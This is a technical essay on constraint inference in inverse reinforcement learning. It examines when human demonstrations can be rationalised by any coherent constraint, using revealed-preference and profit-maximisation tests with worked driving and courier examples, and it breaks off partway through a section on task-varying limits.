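# Testing whether human demonstrations are consistent with any coherent constraint structure

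## What constraint inference assumes about the people it learns from

Constraint inference is a branch of machine learning that tries to recover the limits people respect by watching them act. One such limit is the gap a highway driver keeps to the car in front. No sign specifies the distance, and the driver probably could not give it in metres, but the gap grows in rain and at speed and shrinks in slow, dense traffic. The learner assumes that people were pursuing some goal about as well as they could. Where their behaviour falls short of what would best serve that goal alone, the learner attributes the difference to limits they were respecting.

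Engineers want to learn such limits from demonstrations because the limits are hard to write down. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) notes that drivers settle on an implicit speed limit and a minimum gap based on the traffic, the rules of the road, the weather and social norms. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) gives tailgating as an example of something that is easier to avoid in a demonstration than to define formally. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) points out that "minimise travel time" is a reasonable goal to give a human driver, who will know not to endanger passers-by, but a software agent has to be given that limit as well. A learned limit may also carry over to other agents.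 The same researchers learned a position limit from a simulated four-legged robot and imposed it on two others, one of them a copy with two disabled legs, and both reached the level of an expert.

### Rewards, costs and limits

A demonstration is a recorded choice or course of action by a person doing a task. A driver's demonstration might give the position, speed and acceleration at every moment of a trip, a sequence researchers call a trajectory. A reward function, which economists would call a utility function, scores outcomes by how well they serve the goal of the task. A constraint is a limit on what the demonstrator may do, either a forbidden set of options or a cap on some cost.

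The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which an action in one state leads to the next, and a reward for each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A constrained Markov decision process, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, adds a cost function $c$ and a budget $\alpha$. The best policy $\pi$ is then the one that solves

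$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \alpha ,$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that gives later steps less weight. With non-negative costs and a budget of zero, any action that carries a cost is off limits, and the constraint is hard. With a positive budget the constraint is soft and has to hold only on average. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, used the rule "do not use more than 3 units of energy" to show the difference: as a hard constraint it binds every single run, while as a soft one it allows some runs to use more so long as others use less.

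Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) infers constraints from demonstrations. The learner receives the demonstrations, the reward function and an environment without the constraint, and looks for a cost function under which an optimal agent would have behaved as the demonstrators did. Most methods assume the reward is known. Without that assumption, a driver who hangs back in a recording might be obeying a constraint or might dislike being close to other cars, and the learner could not tell which. Gaurav and colleagues acknowledged that it is difficult to distinguish obeying a constraint from maximising a reward, and fixed the reward for simplicity.

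### How the likelihood picks a constraint

Many ICRL methods descend from Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They started from the maximum-entropy model of behaviour that Brian Ziebart and colleagues had published in 2008, in which people usually choose good trajectories but sometimes choose worse ones. The calculation begins by giving each trajectory $\tau$ a weight of $\exp(\beta R(\tau))$, where $R(\tau)$ is its total reward. The number $\beta$ describes how closely the demonstrator optimises: at zero the choices are random, and as it grows only the best trajectory survives. Next, any trajectory that touches the forbidden set $C$ gets a weight of zero. Dividing by the sum of all remaining weights, $Z(C)$, turns the weights into probabilities:

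$$P(\tau \mid C) = \frac{\exp(\beta R(\tau))\,\mathbb{1}_C(\tau)}{Z(C)} .$$

Here $\mathbb{1}_C(\tau)$ is 1 for a permitted trajectory and 0 for a forbidden one. The likelihood of a dataset is the product of these probabilities over all demonstrations, and the learner picks the $C$ that maximizes it.

The rewards and the demonstrations are fixed, so the learner can raise the likelihood only by shrinking $Z(C)$. It does this by forbidding as much as possible of what an unconstrained optimiser would probably have done, without forbidding anything a demonstrator did. Anwar and colleagues illustrated this with two bridges, the lower of which is the quicker way to the goal but has a lion on it. The expert knows about the lion and takes the upper bridge, but the learner's simulator contains no lion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lower route earns −2, the upper route −4, and $\beta$ is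 1. Without a constraint, the model gives the upper route a probability of $1/(1+e^2)$, about 12%, so the probability that ten demonstrators would all take it is roughly six in ten billion. If the learner forbids the lower bridge, that probability rises to 1.

On its own, this maximisation would forbid everything that nobody demonstrated, so the methods favour small constraint sets. Scobee and Sastry added constraints one at a time, each on a single state, action or feature, and always chose the one that ruled out the most remaining probability. Anwar and colleagues replaced the list of forbidden items with a neural network that scores each state and action between 0 and 1, and added a penalty that pushes the scores towards "allowed". Their algorithm alternates between training a policy under the current constraint and adjusting the constraint to separate that policy's trajectories from the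 expert's. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extended the likelihood to environments where chance affects an action's outcome.

All of these procedures return a best-fitting constraint whether or not a good one exists. In the bridge example, if five of the ten demonstrators take each bridge, the learner can forbid neither, so it returns no constraint as the best fit. Yet under the unconstrained model, only about one demonstrator in ten would take the upper bridge, and five or more would do so in only about one in 280 groups of ten. Perhaps the demonstrators differ from one another, or some of them like the view. The maximisation cannot detect the poor fit because it only compares candidate constraints with each other.

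Scobee and Sastry measured misfit as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed trajectories and those the model predicts. Their search for constraints stops once adding another would reduce the divergence by no more than a set threshold. It therefore ends in the same way whether the remaining divergence is small or is large but can't be reduced by any available constraint.

The method of Gaurav and colleagues has the same property. It trains the best policy under the current constraint, then raises the cost of what that policy did while keeping the expert's average cost within budget, and repeats. In the idealised version, every policy that earns more reward than the expert eventually becomes infeasible, and only the expert's behaviour is left. The loop does not require the expert to have had a constraint. Gaurav and colleagues listed suboptimal experts as a limitation and expected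 the method to learn "alternative constraints such that the provided demonstrations become optimal". They offered this as a hypothesis, but it follows fairly directly from how the loop works. Yang and Sibai described a milder case. If an expert departs from the expected course for reasons unrelated to safety, the learned constraint includes the safe states that the expert skipped.

The founding paper did include a trial on people, in which Scobee and Sastry used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They divided the floor into one-foot squares, learned a reward function from walks without the obstacle, and then ran constraint inference on the walks with it. The method marked enough of the obstacle's squares as constraints to make walking through the rest unlikely. It also marked three squares where nothing stood. This is decent evidence that the method can find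 a physical object that everyone has to avoid. But the researchers could tell that the three squares were errors only because they knew where the obstacle was, and nobody knows in the same way what gap a driver privately considers safe.

### Trained agents in place of people

By 2022, research groups were mostly testing ICRL algorithms on environments they had built themselves, often with expert data they had generated by hand. Liu and colleagues set out to build a common benchmark. To score an algorithm, they needed to know the true constraints, but they wrote that "the exact constraints satisfied by human drivers are unknown" and concluded that they could not use real-world datasets as expert demonstrations.

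So they added the constraints themselves, limiting how far the robot could move along one axis in each of five simulated tasks. Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, could not go further back than −3. They then trained an expert for each task with PPO-Lagrange. PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. The Lagrange part adds a penalty for breaking the constraint and raises that penalty while the agent breaks the constraint too often. They then ran the trained experts and kept only the runs that satisfied the constraint as demonstrations.

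This construction guarantees that a single fixed constraint exists and that every demonstration satisfies it. It does not quite guarantee that the demonstrator acted optimally. Liu and colleagues warned that the recorded trajectories might not earn the highest possible reward, and in some easier environments the inference algorithms outperformed the experts they had learned from.

The benchmark's highway environments look closer to human data because they use HighD, a collection of vehicle trajectories that drones recorded above German highways. Liu and colleagues cut the recordings into 3,041 short scenarios. In each one, an agent drives one car while the surrounding cars follow their recorded paths, so the human drivers serve as traffic. The demonstrations, however, come from PPO-Lagrange agents trained either to stay at or below 40 metres per second or to keep at least 20 metres from other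 cars. The paper's wording can confuse readers, since it describes the task as following constraints learned from human drivers' trajectories. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes inferring the constraints that human drivers follow.

An appendix to the benchmark paper explains how the researchers chose the two numbers. They first tried speed limits of 30 and 35 metres per second, closer to the legal limit in most countries. In many scenarios the recorded car was already going faster than that at the start, so the agent broke the limit immediately. They also tried gaps of 40 and 60 metres, nearer to the common advice to stay two seconds behind, but the trained agent then often left the road to keep its distance. They settled on values that an agent could respect and still drive well. This choice is sensible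 for a benchmark, but it is very weak evidence of which limits the recorded drivers had in mind, although 35 metres per second was evidently not the limit for many of them.

Even when the demonstrations followed a known constraint, the algorithms did not recover it reliably. On the highway tasks, policies trained on the learned constraints broke the true speed limit in 14 to 33% of test runs and the true distance limit in 19 to 41%, depending on the algorithm. Results from the benchmark's small grid worlds, where a map can show the entire constraint, suggest that an algorithm can reproduce what a demonstrator does and still be wrong about what the demonstrator was avoiding. Most algorithms learned policies there that matched the expert's well, but the constraints they recovered differed considerably from the true ones and were usually too large.

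Liu and colleagues also studied experts who break the rules. They inserted random actions while generating the data, until 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories contained a violation. On Half-Cheetah, the learned policies broke the true constraint more often and collected less reward as that share rose. Performance fell most for two methods that train a classifier to tell expert behaviour from generated behaviour. A maximum-entropy method was the most robust, although its performance also dropped markedly at 80%. This is the benchmark's closest approximation of a fallible human, but it is a narrow one, because the mistakes are random and the experimenters built in a single fixed constraint. The experiment doesn't include people whose limits change from day to day for no reason that a rule could capture.

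### Experts and human recordings since 2022

The 2024 survey by Liu and colleagues noted that the field's test beds were still mostly simulated, and several newer methods have also been tested in simulation. *ILCL* (July 2025), which learns constraints that extend over time, compared algorithms on tasks where the experimenters knew the true constraints, and gave every algorithm features related to them. Yang and Sibai said the expert could be human, but generated their own demonstrations with safety controllers they had designed. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, defined their expert data as solutions to an optimal control problem and tested the method in simulation. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) models people more realistically, with aggressive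 and cautious drivers sharing the same speed limits and lane boundaries, but evaluates its method in a grid world.

Other researchers have learned constraints from recordings of people. *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023) extracted explicit numerical rules from the human trajectories in HighD. *DRIVE* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) learned from drone recordings of real traffic and was tested on further recordings from intersections, highways and roundabouts. The method fits a cost to the changes in position and speed that drivers made, treats a change as acceptable when its cost is at most 0.05, and plans new trajectories within that bound. The paper reported that the plans violated the learned constraint 0.0% of the time.

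The metric behind that figure counts the moments at which a planned trajectory exceeds the learned bound, and the planner enforces the same bound. A score of zero therefore confirms that the planner works. It is no evidence that the recorded drivers shared a limit, since drivers with nothing in common would also have yielded a fitted cost and a bound for the planner to obey. The difficulty that Liu and colleagues identified in 2022 remains. Human recordings provide no true constraint to score against, so an evaluation has to score against something else.

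### Whether any constraint fits

Even when the true constraint is unknown, an evaluation can test whether any coherent constraint structure fits the demonstrations. Such a structure is one set of limits, stable across tasks or varying by a stated rule, under which every demonstration is the best permitted option. If one exists, it rationalises the data, economists' term for explaining every observation as the best choice under some model of a stated class. If none exists, an ICRL algorithm will still return a constraint, but it will misdescribe at least some of what the people did.

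Economists have worked on a question of the same form since 1938, when Paul Samuelson proposed to study consumers through their choices alone. The basic inference, called revealed preference, is that a person who picks one option when another was available finds the first at least as good. Several choices together can contradict any single ranking of the options. Suppose a driver keeps 40 metres when 20 would also have been possible, and on another day keeps 20 when 40 was possible. If the driver strictly prefers one gap to the other, no single ranking explains both days. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) extends this to cycles of any length. Constraint inference applies the same reasoning to a different unknown. The economist knows which options were open and infers the ranking, while the constraint learner takes the ranking from the reward function and infers which options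 were open. Scobee and Sastry described an earlier method by Glen Chou and colleagues in nearly these terms: if the demonstrator could have earned more by passing through some region and did not, a constraint must have been in the way. This follows only if the demonstrator would have taken the better path had it been open, an assumption that needs to be tested with people.

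## Stating a hypothesis that demonstrations could refute

The claim that some constraint explains a person's behaviour is empty until a tester narrows it. Suppose a woman walks from a door to a desk by way of the window. If every other path was off limits, hers was the best permitted path. The same reasoning would explain a walk through the kitchen, or three laps of the room first. Demonstrations can count against the hypothesis only if it rules out some behaviour they could have shown. A tester rules behaviour out by making assumptions about the reward, the constraint and the person's competence.

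### Explanations that fit any behaviour

A constraint that forbids everything undemonstrated fits any single demonstration. Penalizing large constraints makes the learner less likely to choose it, but it still fits. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) warned that such a constraint would probably work badly on a new task, because it forbids safe behaviour that the demonstrator happened not to use as well as unsafe behaviour.

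Rewards have a trivial explanation of their own. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied how to recover a reward function from behaviour that is optimal, and named degeneracy as a key issue: a large set of reward functions makes the same policy optimal. Label the action that the policy takes in each state $a_1$. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action $a$,

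$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0 ,$$

where $P_a$ is the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$, $R$ lists the reward in each state, and the inequality applies to every entry. The product $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$ gives the long-run value of each state, so the condition is that switching to $a$ for one step never leads somewhere better on average. If $R$ is the same number everywhere, all states have the same value, the left side is zero, and the condition holds for any policy at all. Someone who is indifferent to everything cannot choose badly.

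Ruling out constant rewards does not help much on its own. A reward of 1 for whatever the person did in each state, and 0 for anything else, is not constant and makes the observed policy uniquely optimal. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This is a sensible way to pick one reward from many, but it still returns a reward for every policy.

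### Why behaviour cannot separate goals from mistakes

A recording of a driver hanging back would look the same whether the driver was obeying a limit on following distance, disliked being close to the car ahead, or was trying to tailgate and misjudging the distance.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) examined how far a learner can use people's behaviour to distinguish what they want from how poorly they pursue it. They modelled a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner represents all of the person's skill and biases. A pair $(p, R)$ explains an observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. They assumed that the learner already knows the whole policy, so a shortage of data is not an issue.

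Their first theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function, some planner maps the reward function to $\pi$. The proof is one line, because a planner that returns $\pi$ for every reward function is enough. Behaviour alone therefore places no restriction on the reward. Drawing on a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, they also showed that whatever policy a machine follows on the person's behalf, its shortfall is at least half of the worst possible under some reward function that the behaviour has not excluded.

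The natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object, and listed three absurd pairs that explain any policy:

- the planner that always returns $\pi$, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a greedy planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what $\pi$ does and 0 otherwise;
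- a planner that takes the action with the *lowest* immediate reward, with the previous reward negated.

Applying $p$ to $R$ generates $\pi$, so no pair that explains $\pi$ can be much shorter than the shortest program for $\pi$. Each absurd pair adds only a few instructions to that program, so its length is close to the minimum. Negating both the planner and the reward in the sensible pair also adds only a few instructions and leaves the behaviour unchanged, but the resulting pair describes a person who wants the opposite of what she really wants and is correspondingly bad at getting it.

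Critics have mostly disputed the further claim that the sensible pair is more complicated than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann offered this as a conjecture, with qualitative support. A sensible pair has to specify how biased the person is in every situation, for example why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The critics reply that a sensible pair could be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate behaviour that is itself very complicated. They add that the same argument would apply to physics. A physicist could split the history of the universe into empty initial conditions and a "law" that lists every event, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. Others argue that people seem to report on the split directly when they say they would be exercising if they were more rational. But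 an utterance is also behaviour, and a learner needs some assumption before treating it as honest. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and think people must share some of them, since people often agree about who is being irrational.

The conjecture looks like the weak part of the paper, and the critics are probably right that it is unproven. Their objection doesn't affect the negated version of the sensible pair, however, because it is only a few instructions longer than the original, whichever pair is shortest. The dispute also matters less for testing than it seems, because a preference for simplicity ranks explanations without making any set of demonstrations impossible. The tester has to fix the planner in advance, for example by assuming that people choose the best permitted option or come within 10% of it. A failed test then counts against the constraint and that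 assumption together.

### What demonstrations can refute in four cases

With the planner fixed, what a test can refute depends on what the tester already knows about the reward and the constraint.

| Case | What demonstrations can refute | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward known, constraint fixed | That one set of permitted options serves every task | Several tasks with different known rewards, and a record of what was physically possible in each |
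| Reward known, limits varying by task | The stated rule for how the limits vary; without a rule, nothing | The same, plus measurements of whatever the limits depend on, such as rain |
| Options known, reward unknown | That one ranking lies behind all the choices | Repeated choices by the same person from different, overlapping sets of options |
| Reward and constraint both unknown | That everyone was optimal under a shared constraint and some non-constant linear reward | Average behaviour in a few agreed features, with at least two more demonstrations than features |

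When the reward is known and the constraint is fixed, a constraint that explains one task can fail on another. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) uses this to locate unsafe regions. It divides the space into cells and searches for a way to label each cell safe or unsafe so that every demonstration touches only safe cells and every physically possible trajectory with a higher reward touches at least one unsafe cell. The search was designed to find a constraint, but there may be no labelling that meets both conditions. Suppose the woman takes her detour to the desk on Monday and crosses the room on other errands later in the week. If a shorter path to the desk runs entirely over squares of floor that she crossed at some point, no set of forbidden squares can explain Monday's detour.

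Chou and colleagues also allowed for imperfect demonstrators, whose costs are at most $1+\delta$ times the lowest possible. With $\delta$ at 0.1, a walk of 11 metres implies only that paths shorter than 10 metres were forbidden.

Of all the constraints that allow the demonstrations, the one that forbids everything else leaves the fewest alternatives to each demonstration. If a demonstration from one task would have earned more in another than the choice made there, the choices violate what economists call the Weak Axiom of Profit Maximization (WAPM). This constraint then fails, and so does every other fixed constraint on whole options. Two demonstrations can be enough to show a violation, but identifying the constraint takes far more. Kim and colleagues gave a condition under which demonstrations determine the constraint up to scale. It requires as many distinct optimal policies as there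 are state-action pairs, and each policy must reach the constraint's limit. A grid of 100 squares with four moves would need 400 such policies.

If limits can vary freely by task, the trivial explanation returns, because each task can have its own set of forbidden alternatives. But real limits often vary, as a driver's safe gap does with the weather. The hypothesis therefore needs a rule for how they vary, such as "anything permitted in rain is also permitted on a dry road". Suppose a driver keeps a gap of 60 metres on a dry road and 40 in rain, and the known reward is higher for the shorter gap in both conditions. These demonstrations contradict the rule. If 40 metres was permitted in rain, it was also permitted on the dry road, and a driver maximising reward would have chosen it there. A driver who keeps 40 metres on a dry road and 60 in rain is consistent with the rule, which allows stricter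 limits in rain.

If the tester knows the options but not the reward, only choices that conflict with each other, such as the cycles that GARP excludes, can refute the hypothesis. A single choice from one set of options cannot conflict with anything, so the test needs overlapping sets and a ranking that stays the same across them.

### When both the reward and the constraint are unknown

When we record people's behavior, we often know neither their rewards nor their constraints. Drivers at an intersection, for example, have different destinations and preferred speeds, and usually nobody has asked them about either. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) addresses this case with a method called CoCoRL. Each demonstrator may have a different unknown reward, but all obey the same unknown constraints.

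CoCoRL describes a policy $\pi$ by a vector $f(\pi)$ of expected discounted totals of features such as speed or closeness to other cars. It assumes that each cost is a weighted sum of features, so each limit has the form $\phi^\top f(\pi) \le \xi$. If two policies satisfy such a limit, any mixture of them does too, because its cost lies between theirs. The permitted set is therefore convex, and every weighted average of the demonstrations is safe. These averages form the convex hull of the demonstrations, which CoCoRL treats as the permitted set when it plans for a new goal. In simulations of grid worlds and an intersection, with synthetic demonstrations, it returned safe policies where methods that inferred only rewards often did not.

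Lindner and colleagues proved that a learner cannot safely go beyond the hull, because for any policy outside it, some combination of rewards and limits fits all the demonstrations and makes that policy unsafe. Staying within the hull rules out everything except demonstrated behaviour and mixtures of it. Kim and colleagues objected that a learner restricted in this way may do very badly on a new task. The hull is also a problem for a tester, because it fits any set of demonstrations if the rewards are allowed to be constant.

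Excluding constant rewards leaves one thing to test. Let $x_0$ be the feature vector of one demonstration and $x_1, \dots, x_k$ those of the others. If $x_0$ lies strictly inside the hull of the others, it is a weighted average of them in which every weight $\lambda_j$ is positive. Now suppose that $x_0$ was optimal for a linear reward with weights $\theta$. All the other demonstrations obeyed the shared limits, so they were permitted too, and none of them can score higher:

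$$\theta^\top x_j \le \theta^\top x_0 \ \text{ for every } j, \qquad \text{while} \qquad \theta^\top x_0 = \sum_j \lambda_j\, \theta^\top x_j .$$

An average can match or exceed all its members only if they are equal. The reward must then give every demonstration the same score, which only $\theta = 0$ does if the demonstrations spread out in every direction of the feature space. So $x_0$ was not optimal under a non-constant reward. Conversely, if every demonstration lies on the boundary of the hull, the hull itself can serve as the constraint, and each demonstration is optimal for some non-constant linear reward. Under these assumptions, the only test needed is whether every demonstration lies on the boundary.

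A small example with invented numbers shows how much the result depends on the features. Score four drivers from 0 to 1 on speed and on closeness to other cars:

| Driver | Speed | Closeness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.4 |

D is exactly the average of A, B and C. Unless D gives zero weight to both speed and closeness, at least one of the others did better by D's weights. But D may prefer a moderate speed, which no linear reward on these two features can express. If we add squared speed as a third feature, D's value is 0.25, while the average for A, B and C is 0.31. The data then pass the test because D is no longer inside the convex hull of the other three.

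Adding features generally makes the test easier to pass. Lindner and colleagues noted that assuming linear costs loses no generality in a finite environment if the features count visits to every state–action pair, but with that many features, even a small grid would need hundreds of demonstrations before one could be expected to fall inside the hull of the rest. Noise can also move a point into or out of the hull, because $f(\pi)$ is an average over many runs and a person who makes a trip once supplies only a single draw.

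The same geometry also predicts which policies must be unsafe. In an appendix, Lindner and colleagues assumed that every demonstrator is optimal and that each reward separates at least two demonstrations. Under these assumptions, a policy must be unsafe if permitting it would leave an existing demonstration strictly inside the hull. For example, if A, B and C are the only demonstrations, a new driver at speed 0.11 and closeness 0.14 would leave A strictly inside the hull. A tester could mark the unsafe regions using half of the demonstrations and check whether any from the other half fall in them.

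Interior points are safe and add nothing to the hull, so CoCoRL can skip them when it builds the set. For a tester, though, they are the only evidence against the model. But if people are Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose as in the maximum-entropy model, every permitted policy has some chance of appearing, so interior points no longer count against the model.

A better-designed study can avoid much of this. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025), a method for controlling robots from language instructions, collects two equal-sized groups of demonstrations for each example task. The unsafe region changes the best trajectory in only one of the groups. A tester could learn the reward from the other group, then treat it as known when testing the constraint, much as Scobee and Sastry learned a reward from people walking across an empty floor before adding an obstacle. This requires the reward to be the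 same in both groups, which *DEMONSTRATE* assumes for all of its tasks.

### Questions to settle before looking at the data

In all four cases, a tester who sees the data first can usually find some version of the hypothesis that passes. The tester therefore needs to answer four questions in writing before looking at the data.

1. Whose constraint is it? Pooling drivers assumes that they share a limit. If one never goes below 20 metres and another never below 40, each may be perfectly consistent, yet together they fail any test of a single limit when both would have gained from driving closer. Testing people one at a time avoids this but needs more demonstrations from each.
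2. Over which tasks does it hold? The rule against breaking plates that Kim and colleagues use as an example should apply both to making toast and to clearing the table, while a minimum gap on the highway may not apply in a car park. The tasks also have to include some in which the limit gets in the way, since a limit that never costs the demonstrator anything leaves no trace.
3. For how long is it stable? A new driver's idea of a safe gap may change within weeks. A tester who chooses the time window afterwards can keep splitting the record until every piece passes, and a piece with one demonstration in it always will.
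4. Which features describe it? Squared speed rescued driver D, and in the method of Chou and colleagues a finer grid has a similar effect, because people cross a smaller share of the cells and more of them remain free to be forbidden. The tester should be able to defend each feature as something the demonstrators could perceive and might have cared about.

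## Testing for an unknown constraint when the goal is known

Most ICRL methods take the reward as given and infer the constraint. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes them from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning in this way. Economists who study firms have worked on a problem with the same structure since the 1940s. They can use market prices to calculate what any production plan would earn, so prices correspond to the reward. They cannot observe which plans the firm can carry out, so the technology is the unknown constraint. Their test of whether any technology could explain a firm's choices applies to demonstrations almost unchanged.

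### The Weak Axiom of Profit Maximization

Economists write a production plan as a list $y$ of net outputs, with positive numbers for goods the firm makes and negative numbers for goods it uses up. At prices $p$ the plan earns $p \cdot y$. Suppose an economist records the prices $p^t$ and the chosen plan $y^t$ on several occasions $t$. The records satisfy WAPM if

$$p^t \cdot y^t \;\ge\; p^t \cdot y^s \quad \text{for every pair of occasions } s \text{ and } t .$$

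In words, no plan the firm chose on another occasion would have earned more at this occasion's prices. According to Dasgupta's *Stochastic Production and the Law of Supply* (1999), Paul Samuelson noted in 1947 that a profit-maximising firm must satisfy this condition, and Hanoch and Rothschild pointed out in 1972 that it is also sufficient. The name comes from Varian's *The Nonparametric Approach to Production Analysis* (1984), which showed how to test firms' records without assuming any formula for the technology.

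A failure is easier to interpret when the test doesn't assume a formula. Lim and Shumway (1989) observed in *State-Level Nonparametric Tests of Profit Maximization* that when an estimated production function fits badly, it is almost impossible to tell whether the firm failed to maximise profit or the economist chose the wrong function. An ICRL researcher faces the same uncertainty when a neural network fits demonstrations badly.

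This section uses one example throughout, with invented numbers. A bicycle courier decides how many kilos of parcels and of letters to take on a trip. The tester knows what each kilo pays and wants to know which limits on her load the courier respects. Task 1 pays 3 euros a kilo for parcels and 1 euro a kilo for letters, so its reward weights are (3, 1). The courier takes 2 kilos of parcels and 4 of letters, or (2, 4). Task 2 has weights (1, 3), and she takes (4, 2). In a later variant, she takes (4, 4) on task 2 instead.

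| Load (parcels, letters) | Pay on task 1 | Pay on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 4), chosen on task 1 | 10 | 14 |
| (4, 2), chosen on task 2 | 14 | 10 |
| (4, 4), chosen on task 2 in the variant | 16 | 16 |

The courier earned 10 euros on each task but would have earned 14 by carrying the load she chose on the other task, so each comparison violates WAPM. A total limit of 6 kilos would permit both loads, but if she had maximised her pay under that limit, she would have carried 6 kilos of parcels on task 1 and earned 18 euros.

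### Why the comparisons are enough

The same condition works for any kind of option, including a route or a whole policy. For each task $k$, let $u_k$ be the known reward, $A_k$ the set of options that were physically available, and $x_k$ the demonstration. A fixed constraint is one set $F$ of permitted options that applies in every task. It rationalises the data if each $x_k$ scores highest on $u_k$ among the options that are in both $F$ and $A_k$. Such a set exists exactly when

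$$u_k(x_k) \;\ge\; u_k(x_j) \quad \text{for all } k \text{ and } j \text{ with } x_j \in A_k .$$

To see that the condition is necessary, suppose some $F$ rationalises the data. The person chose $x_j$ in task $j$, so $x_j$ belongs to $F$. If $x_j$ was also available in task $k$, the person could have chosen it there, so $x_k$ must score at least as well as $x_j$.

To see that the condition is sufficient, suppose that the inequalities hold, and let $F$ contain only the demonstrations. Each demonstration is then permitted, and its only permitted alternatives are the other demonstrations that were available in the same task, none of which scores higher.

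The proof doesn't require the options to be numbers, the reward to be linear or the constraint to have any particular shape. For the courier, it rules out every fixed limit she could apply to a load, whether on weight, bulk, balance or a combination the tester hasn't thought of. It also uses only how each reward ranks the demonstrations, so an error in the reward's units doesn't affect the result. With 20 demonstrations there are at most 380 comparisons, which can be done in a spreadsheet.

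Researchers who infer constraints in operations research usually assume that some feasible region explains the decisions, which is what this test would check. *Expert-Guided Inverse Optimization for Convex Constraint Inference* (2022) infers a feasible region from past decisions that experts accepted or rejected, and assumes that the decision maker is rational and therefore that a fitting region exists. Ren, Mohajerin Esfahani and Georghiou (2025), in *Inverse Optimization via Learning Feasible Regions*, learn regions for known linear objectives by minimising a training loss, which an optimiser can do even if no region explains the decisions exactly.

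A failed test also shows which demonstrations cannot have been optimal. Maindiratta and Banker (1988), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Technical and Allocative Efficiencies in Production*, kept every observed plan in the feasible set but did not require every firm to maximise profit. They then identified the firms whose choices could still be the most profitable under some such set. If all the observed plans were feasible, every other firm fell short of maximum profit, whatever the true technology was. By this method, neither of the courier's original loads could have been optimal. In the variant, (4, 4) could have been optimal, but no fixed constraint can explain (2, 4).

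### What a pass leaves open

If the courier had instead chosen (4, 2) on task 1 and (2, 4) on task 2, she would have earned 14 euros each time, compared with 10 for the alternative. She would have passed the test, but we still would not know her limit.

*Lecture 2*, from a University of Wisconsin–Madison economics course, describes the remaining uncertainty with two bounds. The inner bound contains only the observed choices. The outer bound contains every option except those that would have done better than an observed choice on the occasion when it was made. A set rationalises the data if and only if it includes the inner bound and stays within the outer bound. For the courier, who takes $a$ kilos of parcels and $b$ of letters, the outer bound is the region where $3a + b \le 14$ and $a + 3b \le 14$. It includes the load (3.5, 3.5), which would have paid 14 euros on each task, but the data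 don't show whether she would carry it. On a new task that pays 1 euro a kilo for everything, a robot restricted to her actual loads would earn 6 euros. A robot allowed any load within the outer bound would take (3.5, 3.5) and earn 7, but might break her limit.

Assuming that any mixture of permitted loads is also permitted narrows the gap, because it adds (3, 3) to the inner bound. When rewards are linear and every load is available in every task, this assumption can never cause a failure, since an average of several loads cannot earn a higher reward than the best of them. For the same reason, the comparisons cannot confirm it. The lecture shows that with a convex technology, an economist who observed the firm at every possible set of prices could recover the technology exactly. If the technology has a dent, the firm never has a reason to choose a plan inside it, so the economist can never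 learn whether such a plan was feasible.

Chou and colleagues counted the possible constraints on a grid of 25 cells, where there are about 34 million ways to mark cells as unsafe. After four demonstrations, 256 of these were consistent with the cells the demonstrator had crossed. When they also required every shorter path to touch an unsafe cell, 3 remained. No further task could have separated those 3, because no shorter path ran through just one of the two cells still in doubt. ICRL algorithms choose among the remaining constraints by their usual preference for small constraint sets, as *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) notes.

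Demonstrations from more tasks usually help identify the constraint. Kim and colleagues trained networks to infer the walls of a simulated maze from the routes of trained agents. A network trained on routes to a single goal inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the study's ten tasks, while one trained on all ten approximately recovered the real walls.

### When the limit changes from task to task

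In the variant, the courier takes (2, 4) on task 1 and (4, 4) on task 2. The heavier load would have paid 16 euros on task 1, where she earned 10, so a fixed constraint still can't explain her choices. But perhaps it was windy during task 1, and she was willing to carry more once the wind had dropped.

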